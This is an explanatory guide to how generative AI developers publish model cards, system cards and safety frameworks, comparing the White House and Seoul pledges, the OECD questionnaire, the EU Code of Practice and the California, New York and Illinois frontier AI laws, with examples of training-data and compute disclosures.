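# Transparency reporting standards for generative AI companies

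## What AI companies publish about their models

Generative AI models are programs that produce text, images or computer code on request. A developer is a company that trains such a model and releases or uses it. Most large developers publish transparency reports, which are public documents on what their models can do, where they fail, what harm they might cause and what the company has done about it. Laws and public pledges now commit developers to publishing parts of these reports, but developers still decide much of the content. People outside the company rely mostly on these reports because developers usually don't publish the raw test results or the training data.

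The documents that matter most are the model card, the system card and the safety framework.

A model card is a short, structured description of who built a model, what uses the developer intended, what data went into it and how it scored on tests. The developer writes the card and publishes it with the model. Most readers are choosing a model or building on one.

A system card is longer and describes the model as users will encounter it, including its safeguards. Safeguards are measures that lower risk, such as training the model to refuse certain requests, filtering its answers, monitoring users or limiting who gets access. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, described the card for its GPT-5.6 models as a detailed report of its work to understand and reduce their safety risks before release. The card usually comes out with the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) is dated November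 17, the day the models launched. It covers topics including training data, the company's internal use of the models, and evaluations (tests of what a model can do or how it behaves) in biology, chemistry and hacking. System cards can be very long. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the chapter on the gravest risks starts on page 71. Few customers probably read that far, and the more likely readers are safety researchers, officials, journalists and rival companies.

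A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which risks it tests for, which results trigger which safeguards, and who decides. The developer writes it in advance, without describing any particular model, and revises it from time to time. Readers need the framework to understand a system card. For example, OpenAI stated in the GPT-5.6 card that it was treating the models as "High" for biological and chemical risk, and readers have to look up what "High" means in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, calls its framework a Responsible Scaling Policy.

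These categories are loose, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), for example, fits none of them. It covers several models and sets out a chain of numbered claims, with the argument for each. One claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities.

Companies also revise these documents after publishing them. Anthropic released its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9 and corrected it two days later. Some of the corrections fixed figures labeled with the wrong model's name. In late September, OpenAI (2026) added an appendix to the GPT-6 Astra card covering a new product that runs on the model. Safeguards can also change after a card is published. In *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, Constantin (2026) reported in August that Anthropic had cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% because they were stopping too many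 harmless requests. Descriptions of those blocks from June were therefore out of date by August. Citations of a system card should include the version's date as well as the model's name.

### Where the formats came from

In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) proposed that every dataset, the collection of examples from which a model learns, come with a datasheet. They borrowed the idea from electronics, where every component has a datasheet listing its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. Their datasheet is a set of questions in seven groups: motivation, composition, collection process, preprocessing and labelling, uses, distribution, and maintenance. They worded the questions to discourage yes-or-no answers. They opposed automating the datasheet's completion because they wanted the people building a dataset to think about it while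 they could still change it.

Some months later a group at Google and the University of Toronto, with Gebru among them, made the companion proposal for models. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, asked for one or two pages under nine headings:

- Model Details: who built the model, when, which version and type it is, its licence, and where to send questions.
- Intended Use: the uses and users the developer had in mind, and the uses it considers out of scope.
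- Factors: the groups of people, instruments and surroundings across which performance may vary.
- Metrics: the measures of performance, and why the developer chose them.
- Evaluation Data: the datasets behind the test results.
- Training Data: the same for the data the model learned from, or a bare minimum where the developer cannot share it.
- Quantitative Analyses: the results, with a breakdown by factor and by combinations of factors.
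- Ethical Considerations: sensitive data, possible harms, and steps taken against them.
- Caveats and Recommendations: whatever is left over, such as groups missing from the test data.

Model cards emphasized breaking down results by group. Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student, had found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face, and her later work with colleagues showed that such systems made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women. A single average score would have hidden this. Mitchell and colleagues filled in a card for a model that detects smiles in photographs and found a similar disparity. When the model labelled an older man as smiling, the label was wrong much more often than it was for other groups.

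Many products combine several models with other software and human decisions. Meta argued in *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022) that model cards don't capture this. The same image classifier might flag harmful posts in one product and help recommend posts in another, and a card for the classifier alone wouldn't show which. Meta's first system card covered the ranking of posts in the Instagram feed. *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning*, the research paper behind the idea by Alsallakh, Cheema and colleagues, described the purpose of system cards as giving an overview of a system's components, how they interact and how the system uses data.

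By March 2023, the term "system card" had spread to large language models, and its meaning had changed. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) included a system card that cited both Mitchell's proposal and Meta's. Meta had written for people curious about why they see what they see, while OpenAI focused on the model's dangers. OpenAI had engaged more than 50 experts, in fields from cybersecurity to biological risk, to test the model adversarially. It also published examples comparing an early version of GPT-4 with the launch version. In one, the early version gave steps for making a dangerous chemical and the launch version refused.

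The original model card headings don't suit general-purpose models well. A chatbot that answers questions on any subject has no short list of intended uses, and its score on a test can depend on how the tester phrases the prompt. Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025) observed in *EvalCards* that the model card template does not prescribe how to link each ability to a particular test, prompting method and measure, and has no dedicated place for safety results. Developers have each filled these gaps in their own way.

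### One claim and four questions

Suppose a developer wants to tell the public that its new model gives no serious help with biological weapons. A reader can ask four things about that sentence, and it pays to keep them apart:

1. Has the company disclosed the claim, in words definite enough to be wrong?
2. Can a reader compare it with other companies' claims?
3. Does the evidence support it?
4. Has anyone outside the company checked it?

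A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could give serious help in causing great harm. In one form, the company gives teams a hard task and access to the model, and specialists grade their work. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the results of such an exercise from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 days for an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5. Yet no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The time estimate looks like a good deal of help, but the feasibility scores suggest that the help did not lead to a workable plan. The company has to decide whether these results together count as serious help.

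A disclosure that relies on a word like "serious" is weak, since the word could mean almost anything. Real disclosures are more exact. Anthropic measures its models against its own thresholds, and Mowshowitz reports that it judged Claude Mythos 5.2 not to have crossed the second one for biology, CB-2. A definite claim also has to name the product. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are one underlying model with two sets of safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, while organisations in biomedical research or cybersecurity must apply for Mythos, which has looser limits. A claim about what "the model" will do for a user may therefore be true of Fable and false of Mythos.

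OpenAI rates both GPT-6.2 models "High" for biological and chemical capabilities, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). OpenAI also has a higher level, "Critical". The labels alone don't show whether "High" is above or below CB-2, because each company defined its own levels and chose its own tests. A reader who wants to compare them has to work through both frameworks. Even one company's claims may not be comparable over time. Anthropic noted in its August 2026 risk report that it had changed its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons.

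Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2, but he could not tell what result would have counted as reaching it. The scores go up with each model, the company looks at them and decides, and he doubted that this method would catch a sudden jump in ability beforehand. His complaint is fair, because a test supports the conclusion that a model falls short only if some possible result would have led the company to conclude the opposite. Readers can judge that only when the company names the result in advance.

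Many model cards name outside organisations, but it takes some care to see what each one tested. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined the model in Anthropic's September card for its ability to do AI research, which has no bearing on the biology claim. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card has sections on evaluations by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and Apollo Research, a testing organisation. Some of these evaluations examined whether the model behaves as its makers intend. In 2023, OpenAI thanked its GPT-4 testers by name and added that taking part did not mean they endorsed its plans or policies. None of this testing has to be as demanding as an outside audit, in which an independent party uses non-public information to check a developer's claims against a stated standard.

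A company's reporting can be strong in one respect and weak in others. A company can publish a specific claim without supporting evidence. Two companies can report the same test in the same format even though both ran it carelessly. A company may also never publish a careful result that an outsider has confirmed.

### What a common format can and cannot do

*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) counted 947 different section names in 100 model cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Information about how to use a model appeared under 97 different labels, and even licence information appeared under eight.

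When companies report in different formats, business customers have to search for the facts they need. A hospital choosing between two models, for example, wants to know how often each one invents facts and under what conditions the developer measured this. If both developers answer under the same heading, the comparison takes minutes. A shared format also makes omissions easier to notice, because an empty heading is easier to spot than a topic missing from a free-form report. Regulators gain the most from a shared format, since they have to read every company's reports and do it again for every new version. Mamirov and colleagues also want developers to publish the core facts as structured data so that computers can compare them.

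The rival company's interest is less obvious. It can compare its own model with others, which Mitchell and colleagues listed among the uses of a model card. A developer that publishes an embarrassing result also looks worse than a competitor that publishes nothing, so it may find it easier to be candid if every company has to report the same information. However, thorough reporting takes staff time and can reveal training methods, and Mamirov and colleagues count both among the reasons why documentation remains uneven.

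A report can be complete and still be false. Mamirov and colleagues also built an automatic scorer, in which three language models read search results about a model and vote on whether each topic is detailed, merely mentioned or absent. Scoring 50 models cost less than $3 in total. The cost is low because the scorer measures only completeness, so a developer that wrote a detailed but false account of its biology tests could get full marks. Gebru and colleagues, who proposed datasheets, warned that a datasheet doesn't prove what a dataset contains. Mitchell and colleagues, who proposed model cards, wrote that a card's accuracy depends on the integrity of its creator, and they recommended third-party audits as well. Dhar and colleagues propose that each report include a complaints process, with a form for disputing its claims, a named team to respond, and published deadlines.

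Evidence about a model's biological weapons risk could also be dangerous to publish. Meta pointed out in 2022 that too much detail about a system can help people attack it, and a full account of where a model's weapons advice fell short could give readers the missing steps. An honest company may therefore have good reason to withhold this evidence, and then only people it allows to see the evidence can tell whether its claim about the risk is true.

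## Which pledges, templates and laws ask for what

A developer's reporting obligations depend on how much computing power went into its model, how much the company earned last year, where it offers the model and which pledges it has signed. The main instruments are two sets of pledges, an international questionnaire, a European code backed by law, and three American state laws.

*Toward a Federal Framework*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, compared nine pledges, proposals and laws as they stood in June 2026. All nine call for developers to write a safety framework, publish at least part of it, assess their models' risks and act to reduce them. CSIS thinks they are alike because many of the same academics, companies and campaign groups worked on several of them at once. The nine differ more over which models and harms they cover.

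### The voluntary pledges

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments at the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in 2024. One commitment concerns public reporting. The companies promised a report for every significant new model they released to the public, covering:

- the safety evaluations they had run, including those for dangerous capabilities where it was responsible to publish them
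- limits on performance that affect what the model should be used for
- the model's effects on societal risks such as bias
- the results of adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave.

The pledge applies to models more powerful overall than GPT-4, Claude 2 and any others released at the time. Breaking it carries no penalty. The companies said they intended it to last until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force. A company might now argue that the state laws have replaced its pledge, but this argument is weak for bias and ordinary performance limits, because those laws require nothing on either.

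The Frontier AI Safety Commitments followed in May 2024, at a summit in Seoul. Sixteen companies signed at first, and CSIS counts 20. They include firms from China, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, so the pledge covers companies that American state laws may never cover. Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The framework was to set thresholds at which severe risks become intolerable and explain what the company would do if a model reached one. In the extreme case, the company would not develop or deploy the model.

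The signatories also promised to be open about how they implement these commitments and to explain how outsiders are involved in assessing risk. They may withhold information if disclosing it would increase risk, or would cause commercial harm out of proportion to the benefit to society, but they should still share more detail with trusted parties such as their home governments. The Seoul pledge has no penalty for noncompliance either. It also doesn't require a report for each model, so a company could keep the pledge with a good framework and no system cards.

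The third voluntary instrument is a questionnaire. The G7 countries agreed on a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in October 2023, through what they called the Hiroshima Process. In February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, launched a reporting framework so that companies could show how they were applying the code. It has seven sections:

1. identifying and evaluating risks
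2. managing risks and securing information
3. transparency reports on AI systems
4. governance and incident management
5. marking AI-generated content
6. research on safety
7. advancing human and global interests.

The OECD publishes the answers online. The first set appeared in April 2025 and included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

The answers are easier to compare than system cards, but most of the questions are about the organisation and its practices, so a company can describe at length how it tests for biological risk without giving the result for any particular model.

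### The EU Code of Practice

The European Commission published its voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. The duties it covers come from the EU's AI Act, which binds any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based. A company can show that it complies with the Act by signing the Code, and one that doesn't sign must show it another way.

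The Code has three chapters:

- **Transparency.** The developer fills in a standard documentation form. Some of the information goes to companies that build on the model, and the rest is for the EU's AI Office and national authorities if they request it.
- **Copyright.** The developer adopts a policy for complying with EU copyright law.
- **Safety and Security.** The developer writes a safety framework and, for each model, a Model Report on its risks and safeguards. Both go to the AI Office.

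The first two chapters apply to general-purpose models. According to CSIS, the basic duties begin when training a model takes about 10²³ operations. The third chapter applies only to models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes this risk above 10²⁵ training operations, and the AI Office can also designate a smaller model as posing it.

The public sees much less of this than the AI Office does. Signatories publish summaries of the framework and the Model Report only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The Act separately requires a public summary of the training data.

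The Code also expects outside evaluators to test the riskiest models. CSIS notes that a developer can skip this testing if the model is similar to one already considered safe, or if the developer can't find suitable evaluators. Industry objected that even with these exceptions, the requirement went beyond the Act.

More than 20 companies had signed by August 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Meta refused to sign. xAI, the developer of Grok, signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the Act's documentation and copyright duties.

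The Act's duties for these models began on August 2, 2025, and the Commission can fine companies for breaking them from August 2, 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can enforce the Act but not the Code, so a signatory that breaks a promise in the Code has not automatically broken the law. It has, however, lost its easiest way of proving that it complied with the Act.

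### California's SB 53

California's law grew out of SB 1047, a much stricter bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. That bill would have required developers to be able to shut their models down. Newsom then asked a group of experts to advise on what should come next. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), set out principles for future laws without backing any particular bill. CSIS highlights its proposals for independent testing of models and for protecting whistleblowers.

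The report's approach became known as "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a guide to putting the law into practice, explains the reasoning. Regulating AI too early may lock in rules that don't work, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. So the state trusts companies, which have most of the expertise, to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence for them. Government bodies then check the companies' claims.

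Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an archived copy of the law, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. That is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The count includes later fine-tuning, so a company that builds on an earlier model must add that model's computation to its own. A frontier developer is any company that has trained such a model or begun to. It counts as large if it and its affiliates had combined revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

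Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must publish a transparency report on its website no later than the day it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. The report must contain:

1. the developer's website
2. a way for people to contact the developer
3. the model's release date
4. the languages it supports
5. the kinds of output it produces, such as text or images
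6. its intended uses
7. any general restrictions or conditions on its use.

A company could fit all of that on a single page. Large developers must add summaries of:

1. their assessments of catastrophic risk from the model
2. the results of those assessments
3. the extent to which outside evaluators took part
4. anything else they did to follow their safety framework for this model.

"Catastrophic risk" here means the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does over $1 billion of damage to property. The incident must also involve a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes the control of its developer or user. A chatbot that gives thousands of people slightly wrong medical advice falls outside the definition,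 however much harm it does in total.

Large developers must also publish a safety framework that covers ten topics, including the company's risk thresholds, safeguards, use of outside assessors and protection of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The company must review the framework every year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days. Developers must report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and large developers must also send it confidential summaries of risks from internal use of their models.

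A developer can comply with the law by including the required information in a system card or model card. Most large companies already write one, so they mainly need to check it against the two lists.

Companies may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. This rule is useful because readers at least learn that something is missing. But the law asks for summaries of the risk assessments, and summaries leave things out, so a company can probably omit an awkward detail without marking a redaction.

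The maximum civil penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. The penalty applies to large developers that fail to publish a required document, fail to report an incident, make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, or fail to follow their own framework. Statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt. Smaller frontier developers also have duties under the law, but the penalty doesn't apply to them.

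A million-dollar penalty is small for a company with billions in revenue. The more important change is probably that a large developer can now be sued for breaking its own published framework, whereas under the Seoul pledge it risked only embarrassment. But the company still writes the framework, and its lawyers now have a reason to keep the wording loose, since a promise to "consider" outside testing is much harder to break than a promise to commission it.

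SB 53's "trust but verify" approach is weaker on verification. In July 2025, legislators added a requirement that large developers hire outside auditors, but they removed it before the final vote, according to CSIS. The state can review incident reports and hear from whistleblowers, whom the law protects, but the law gives it no general power to inspect models. Ziosi and colleagues regard SB 53 as a first step and write that California will need to strengthen its system for evaluating models. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three state laws for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, John Bailey also calls mandated transparency the right starting point, because the technology changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up.

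Newsom has since proposed going further, though none of his proposals is law yet. On November 18, 2026, he called for baseline safety standards, mandatory third-party oversight, emergency powers to shut AI down and a cap on AI systems improving themselves (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template*).

### New York and Illinois

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on the condition that legislators amend it. According to IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, the amendment became law in March 2026 and closely aligned the act with California's law. Summaries of RAISE from 2025 may therefore describe provisions that no longer exist.

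The amended Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It uses California's thresholds for computing power and revenue, and its core reporting duties are much the same. The main differences are these:

- Developers have 72 hours to report a serious incident, where California allows 15 days.
- The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.
- Large developers must file a statement of ownership with the state.
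- There are no whistleblower protections.
- The Act covers only models developed or operated at least partly in New York, and it exempts universities doing research.

The geographical limit may help the law survive a court challenge. Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* notes that SB 53 has no such limit, which could make it more vulnerable under the Dormant Commerce Clause, a constitutional doctrine that stops states from interfering too much with interstate trade.

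Illinois followed in the summer. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a law firm's guide, dates the governor's signature to July 6, 2026, and the law's start to January 1, 2027. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* copies California's lists for the release report almost word for word, and a system card can serve as the report here too. Incident deadlines and penalties match New York's. Illinois also has three requirements that California lacks:

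- The summaries of risk assessments must be machine-readable, so that software can help check the claims.
- Large developers must file an ownership statement, as in New York. Operating in Illinois without one costs $1,000 a day.
- From 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report.

The duty to publish a safety framework and the audits both begin in January 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) also lists the release report among the duties that begin in 2028. The Act does not set that date for the release report, so a cautious developer should be ready to publish one from January 2027.

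Other summaries contain mistakes too. CSIS says SB 53 starts in January 2027, which is a year late, and that it covers only companies above the revenue threshold. The CSIS summary also lists Illinois's incident deadline as 15 days, but the Act allows 72 hours. Summaries are useful for finding out which laws exist, but a company should take its dates and deadlines from the laws themselves.

Outsiders can also have trouble telling which models the state laws cover. CSIS reported that, as of May 2026, the research group Epoch AI tracked only three models above 10²⁶ operations, all from xAI and OpenAI. Those figures are estimates, and companies often don't disclose the real numbers. California requires its Department of Technology to recommend updated definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027, and to consider whether outsiders can check who is covered.

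### Could Washington override the states?

Congress can override all three state laws, and SB 53, by its own terms, doesn't apply where federal law preempts it. According to CSIS, President Trump's executive order of December 2025 created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and set out possible limits on federal funding for states whose laws the administration considers onerous. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a light national law to replace the states' rules. The executive order didn't repeal any state law, so developers still have to comply.

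Two drafts in Congress would go further. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covered a proposal in June from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. According to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, it would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws aimed at the development of AI models, and require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a Senate draft that, like the House draft, would override state AI laws. It would also place a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models.

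If either draft became law, large developers would probably still have to publish something about catastrophic risk, since the House draft requires it directly. The states' specific lists and deadlines might no longer apply. As of September 1, 2026, Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026).

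Each state law also allows for a federal rule that doesn't override it. A state agency can recognise the rule as equivalent, and a developer can then follow it instead. In California and New York, this applies only to incident reporting. Illinois allows it more broadly, but only if the federal rule also requires independent audits.

### Overlaps and gaps

In the table, "public" means the developer publishes the information. An asterisk marks duties or penalties that apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. "Asks" means the OECD's questionnaire covers the subject and the answers are public.

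| Item | White House 2023 | Seoul 2024 | OECD questionnaire | EU Code and AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Pledge | Pledge | Voluntary | Code voluntary, Act binding | In force | From January 2027 | From January 2027 |
| Safety framework | No | Public | Asks about practices | AI Office; public summary if needed | Public* | Public* | Public* from 2028 |
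| Intended uses | Public | No | Asks | AI Office and business customers | Public | Public | Public |
| General capabilities and limitations | Public | No | Asks | AI Office and business customers | No | No | No |
| Training data | No | No | Asks about data quality | Public summary; more for AI Office | No | No | No |
| Bias and other social harms | Public | No | Asks | AI Office, for some harms | No | No | No |
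| Results of severe-risk assessments | Public where responsible | Process only | Asks about methods | AI Office; public summary if needed | Public summary* | Public summary* | Public summary*, machine-readable |
| Role of outside evaluators | No | Public | Asks | AI Office | Public* | Public* | Public* |
| Serious incidents | No | No | Asks about procedures | AI Office, in 2 to 15 days | State, in 15 days | State, in 72 hours | State, in 72 hours |
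| Independent audit | No | No | No | No | No | No | Yearly* from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | None | None | None | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million* | $1 million, then $3 million* | $1 million, then $3 million* |

The pledges, templates and laws overlap most on severe risks, so a large developer can use one good account of its tests for biological weapons and cyberattacks for nearly all of them. The state laws require almost nothing about ordinary performance, so a hospital can't rely on them to find out how often a model invents facts. The EU requires developers to describe a model's limitations, but lets them do so privately to the companies that build on the model. The 2023 White House pledge is still the clearest promise to give the general public this information, though nobody can enforce it directly.

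### One release in California and the EU

An imaginary developer had $2 billion in revenue last year. It trained a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations and plans to release it in California and the EU on December 15, 2026. It has signed the EU Code and made both the White House and Seoul pledges.

The model is above California's threshold and the company is above the state's revenue threshold, so both of California's lists apply. The model is also far above the EU's threshold for systemic risk, so all three chapters of the Code apply. New York and Illinois don't require anything yet.

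A public system card can satisfy more duties than any other document. It should open with the seven basic items and then give the four summaries that large developers owe, which together cover California's release report. For biological weapons, for instance, the card would name the threshold in the company's framework, describe the tests, give the results and say whether outside evaluators took part. If the company adds sections on performance limits, bias and adversarial testing, the card also fulfills the White House pledge. It can also serve as the public summary of the EU Model Report if it covers the extra risks in the Code, such as large-scale manipulation.

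The card can't do everything. The company still needs:

- a published safety framework, which can serve for both California and Seoul, with a version for the AI Office
- the full EU Model Report, which goes to the AI Office
- the EU documentation form, the copyright policy and the public summary of training data
- a notice to the Commission that the model has crossed the systemic-risk line, due within two weeks of the company learning that it has or will
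- confidential summaries for California of any assessments of risk from internal use.

It makes sense to write the EU Model Report first, since it needs the most detail and covers the most risks, and then cut it down into the system card. This order also makes the two documents less likely to contradict each other. If the company described a test result as worrying to the AI Office but reassuring to Californians, the Model Report could become evidence that the system card was misleading.

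If the company then releases a substantially modified version in February 2027 and offers it in New York and Illinois as well, it would need a new or updated card, and Illinois would require the risk summaries in machine-readable form. The company would also need ownership statements on file in both states. The company partly decides for itself whether the new version counts as "substantially modified", because California requires each large developer to explain in its framework how it makes that decision.

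## Describing the model, its training data and its computing power

A report usually starts by describing what the model is, what it is for and what went into making it. The fullest checklist is the EU's *Model Documentation Form*, in the Transparency chapter of the Code of Practice. Crosses beside each field show who can see the answer. Business customers building on the model get the fields marked for them without having to ask. When the AI Office requests information, it must state its legal basis and purpose, and officials must protect any trade secrets in the answers.

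The form has no column for information meant for the public, so ordinary readers rely mainly on the EU's public summary of training content and California's release report under SB 53.

| Field | Business customers | National authorities | AI Office | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name and version | Yes | Yes | Yes | EU summary |
| Types of input and output | Yes | Yes | Yes | SB 53, outputs only |
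| Architecture | Short description | Short description | Short description | Not required |
| Number of parameters | Range | Range | Two significant figures | Not required |
| Intended or forbidden uses | Yes | Yes | Yes | SB 53 |
| Licence | Type | Link to the text | Link to the text | Not required |
| Sources of training data | Broad categories | Description | Description | EU summary |
| Amount of training data | No | One significant figure | Two significant figures | EU summary, in broad bands |
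| Computing power for training | No | Power of ten | Two significant figures | Not required |
| Energy for training | No | Two significant figures | Two significant figures | Not required |

### From the name to the licence

The developer gives the model's unique name, such as "Llama 3.1-405B", and lists its public versions. If the developer built the model by modifying an earlier one, it also names the earlier model. The developer also gives the authorities evidence that the model is genuine. For a downloadable model, this can be a hash, a short code computed from the model's files that changes if anyone alters them.

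The next items to report are the types of input and output the model handles, which may be text, images, audio or video. Business customers also learn the maximum input size, which a hospital would need to know before entering long patient records.

The entry on architecture, the model's basic design, gives readers little information. The recommended length is 20 words, and the form's example, "a transformer architecture", applies to nearly all large language models. The number of parameters, the internal values that training adjusts, is more informative, but only the AI Office gets a figure, while everyone else who sees the form gets one of eight ranges, the highest being "more than 1 trillion".

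The developer can describe either intended or prohibited uses, in about 200 words, and must link to its acceptable use policy if it has one. Since SB 53 requires both, a company that also releases a frontier model in California should describe both. The entry should be specific, because a hospital learns much more from "drafting letters for a doctor to check" than from "healthcare".

Customers can check the licence entry to see whether they may modify the model and pass it on. A downloadable model doesn't always come with permission to do either.

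### Computing power and energy

Several legal thresholds depend on how many operations were used to train a model, but neither the EU nor the three states require developers to publish that number. Some developers have published it voluntarily, including in reports for the December 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index. The index, from Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), scored 13 developers on 100 items.

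Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report* shows how IBM calculated the computing power and energy used to train Granite 3.0 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. Training took 832,102 chip-hours on Nvidia H100 chips. IBM measured about 6.8 × 10¹⁷ operations per chip-hour, which comes to 5.66 × 10²³ operations in total. To calculate energy use, it multiplied the chip-hours by 700 watts and added 30% for the data centre's overheads, giving 757 megawatt-hours.

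Outsiders can check these figures using a common rule of thumb that training takes six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word). With the 12 trillion tokens IBM reports, the rule gives about 5.8 × 10²³ operations, very close to IBM's own number. That puts the model above the EU's threshold for basic duties and far below its threshold for systemic risk.

IBM also reports using 768 chips for 120 days, but 768 chips running continuously would finish 832,102 chip-hours in about 45 days. IBM doesn't explain the gap. The chips may have stood idle for long stretches, or the 120 days may have included other work. The figures are for Granite 3.0, while the index lists Granite 3.3 as the model it assessed. Readers could spot both problems only because IBM had published so much.

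Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report* contains almost no information that can be checked. The main evidence on Grok 3's computing power is a press release claiming "10x the compute of previous state-of-the-art models", which doesn't give a figure or name those models. xAI stated on its website that its data centre had 200,000 chips, but not how many of them had trained Grok 3. Comparing xAI with IBM is a little unfair, since Stanford CRFM (2025) notes that IBM submitted its own report while the index team prepared xAI's, but the team did look for public information and found very little.

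Companies can also stop disclosing information they previously published. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed its training computation, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but none of these in 2025.

### The EU's public summary of training content

The AI Act's public summary is compulsory even for free and open-source models. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out how much detail to give, and the answer depends on where the data came from:

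- Public datasets: the name of every large one, with a link. "Large" means more than 3% of all the public data of that type, such as text or video, that the developer used.
- Web pages the developer collected itself: the name and behaviour of its crawler (a program that visits and copies web pages), the dates, and a list of the top 10% of internet domains by amount of content. Smaller companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.
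- Data licensed from rightsholders: only whether there is any, and of what type.
- Other private datasets: names if they are already publicly known, and otherwise a general description.
- User data: whether the developer trained on people's conversations with its models or on data from its other products.
- Synthetic data, which other AI models generated: the names of those models if they are on the market.

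The developer also describes how it respected copyright owners who had opted out and how it removed illegal content.

The summary doesn't give the exact mixture of sources or list individual works, so a novelist can't use it to find out whether a developer trained on a particular book. The Commission recommends that developers tell rightsholders on request whether they used content from a particular website, but answering is voluntary. Developers report the total size of the training data only as one of three bands. The middle band for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, so two models in it could differ ten-thousandfold in the amount of text they were trained on.

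The summary is due by the time the model goes on the EU market. A developer that keeps training the model on new data must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is significant.

### Vague and usable entries

xAI, since renamed SpacexAI, has now had to fill in the EU template. SpacexAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) is more informative than the Grok 3 report, though still far from IBM's.

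| Field | IBM's Granite, 2025 | Grok 3, 2025 | Grok 4.5, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main public datasets | FineWeb, DCLM-Baseline, StarCoderData, GitHub Clean and IBM's own crawl | Nothing | "publicly available sources from the Internet" |
| Crawler | IBMCrawlerBot | Nothing | xAI Web Crawler |
| Licensed data | From OntoChem, Webhose, IEEE and Scale | Nothing | Yes, text and images |
| User data | None | Privacy policy only | Yes, from Grok and other products |
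| Source of synthetic data | Five named models | Nothing | Grok 4.3 and unnamed models |
| Amount of text | 12 trillion tokens | Nothing | More than 10 trillion tokens |
| Languages | 80% English, with shares for 11 others | Nothing | "strong English coverage" |

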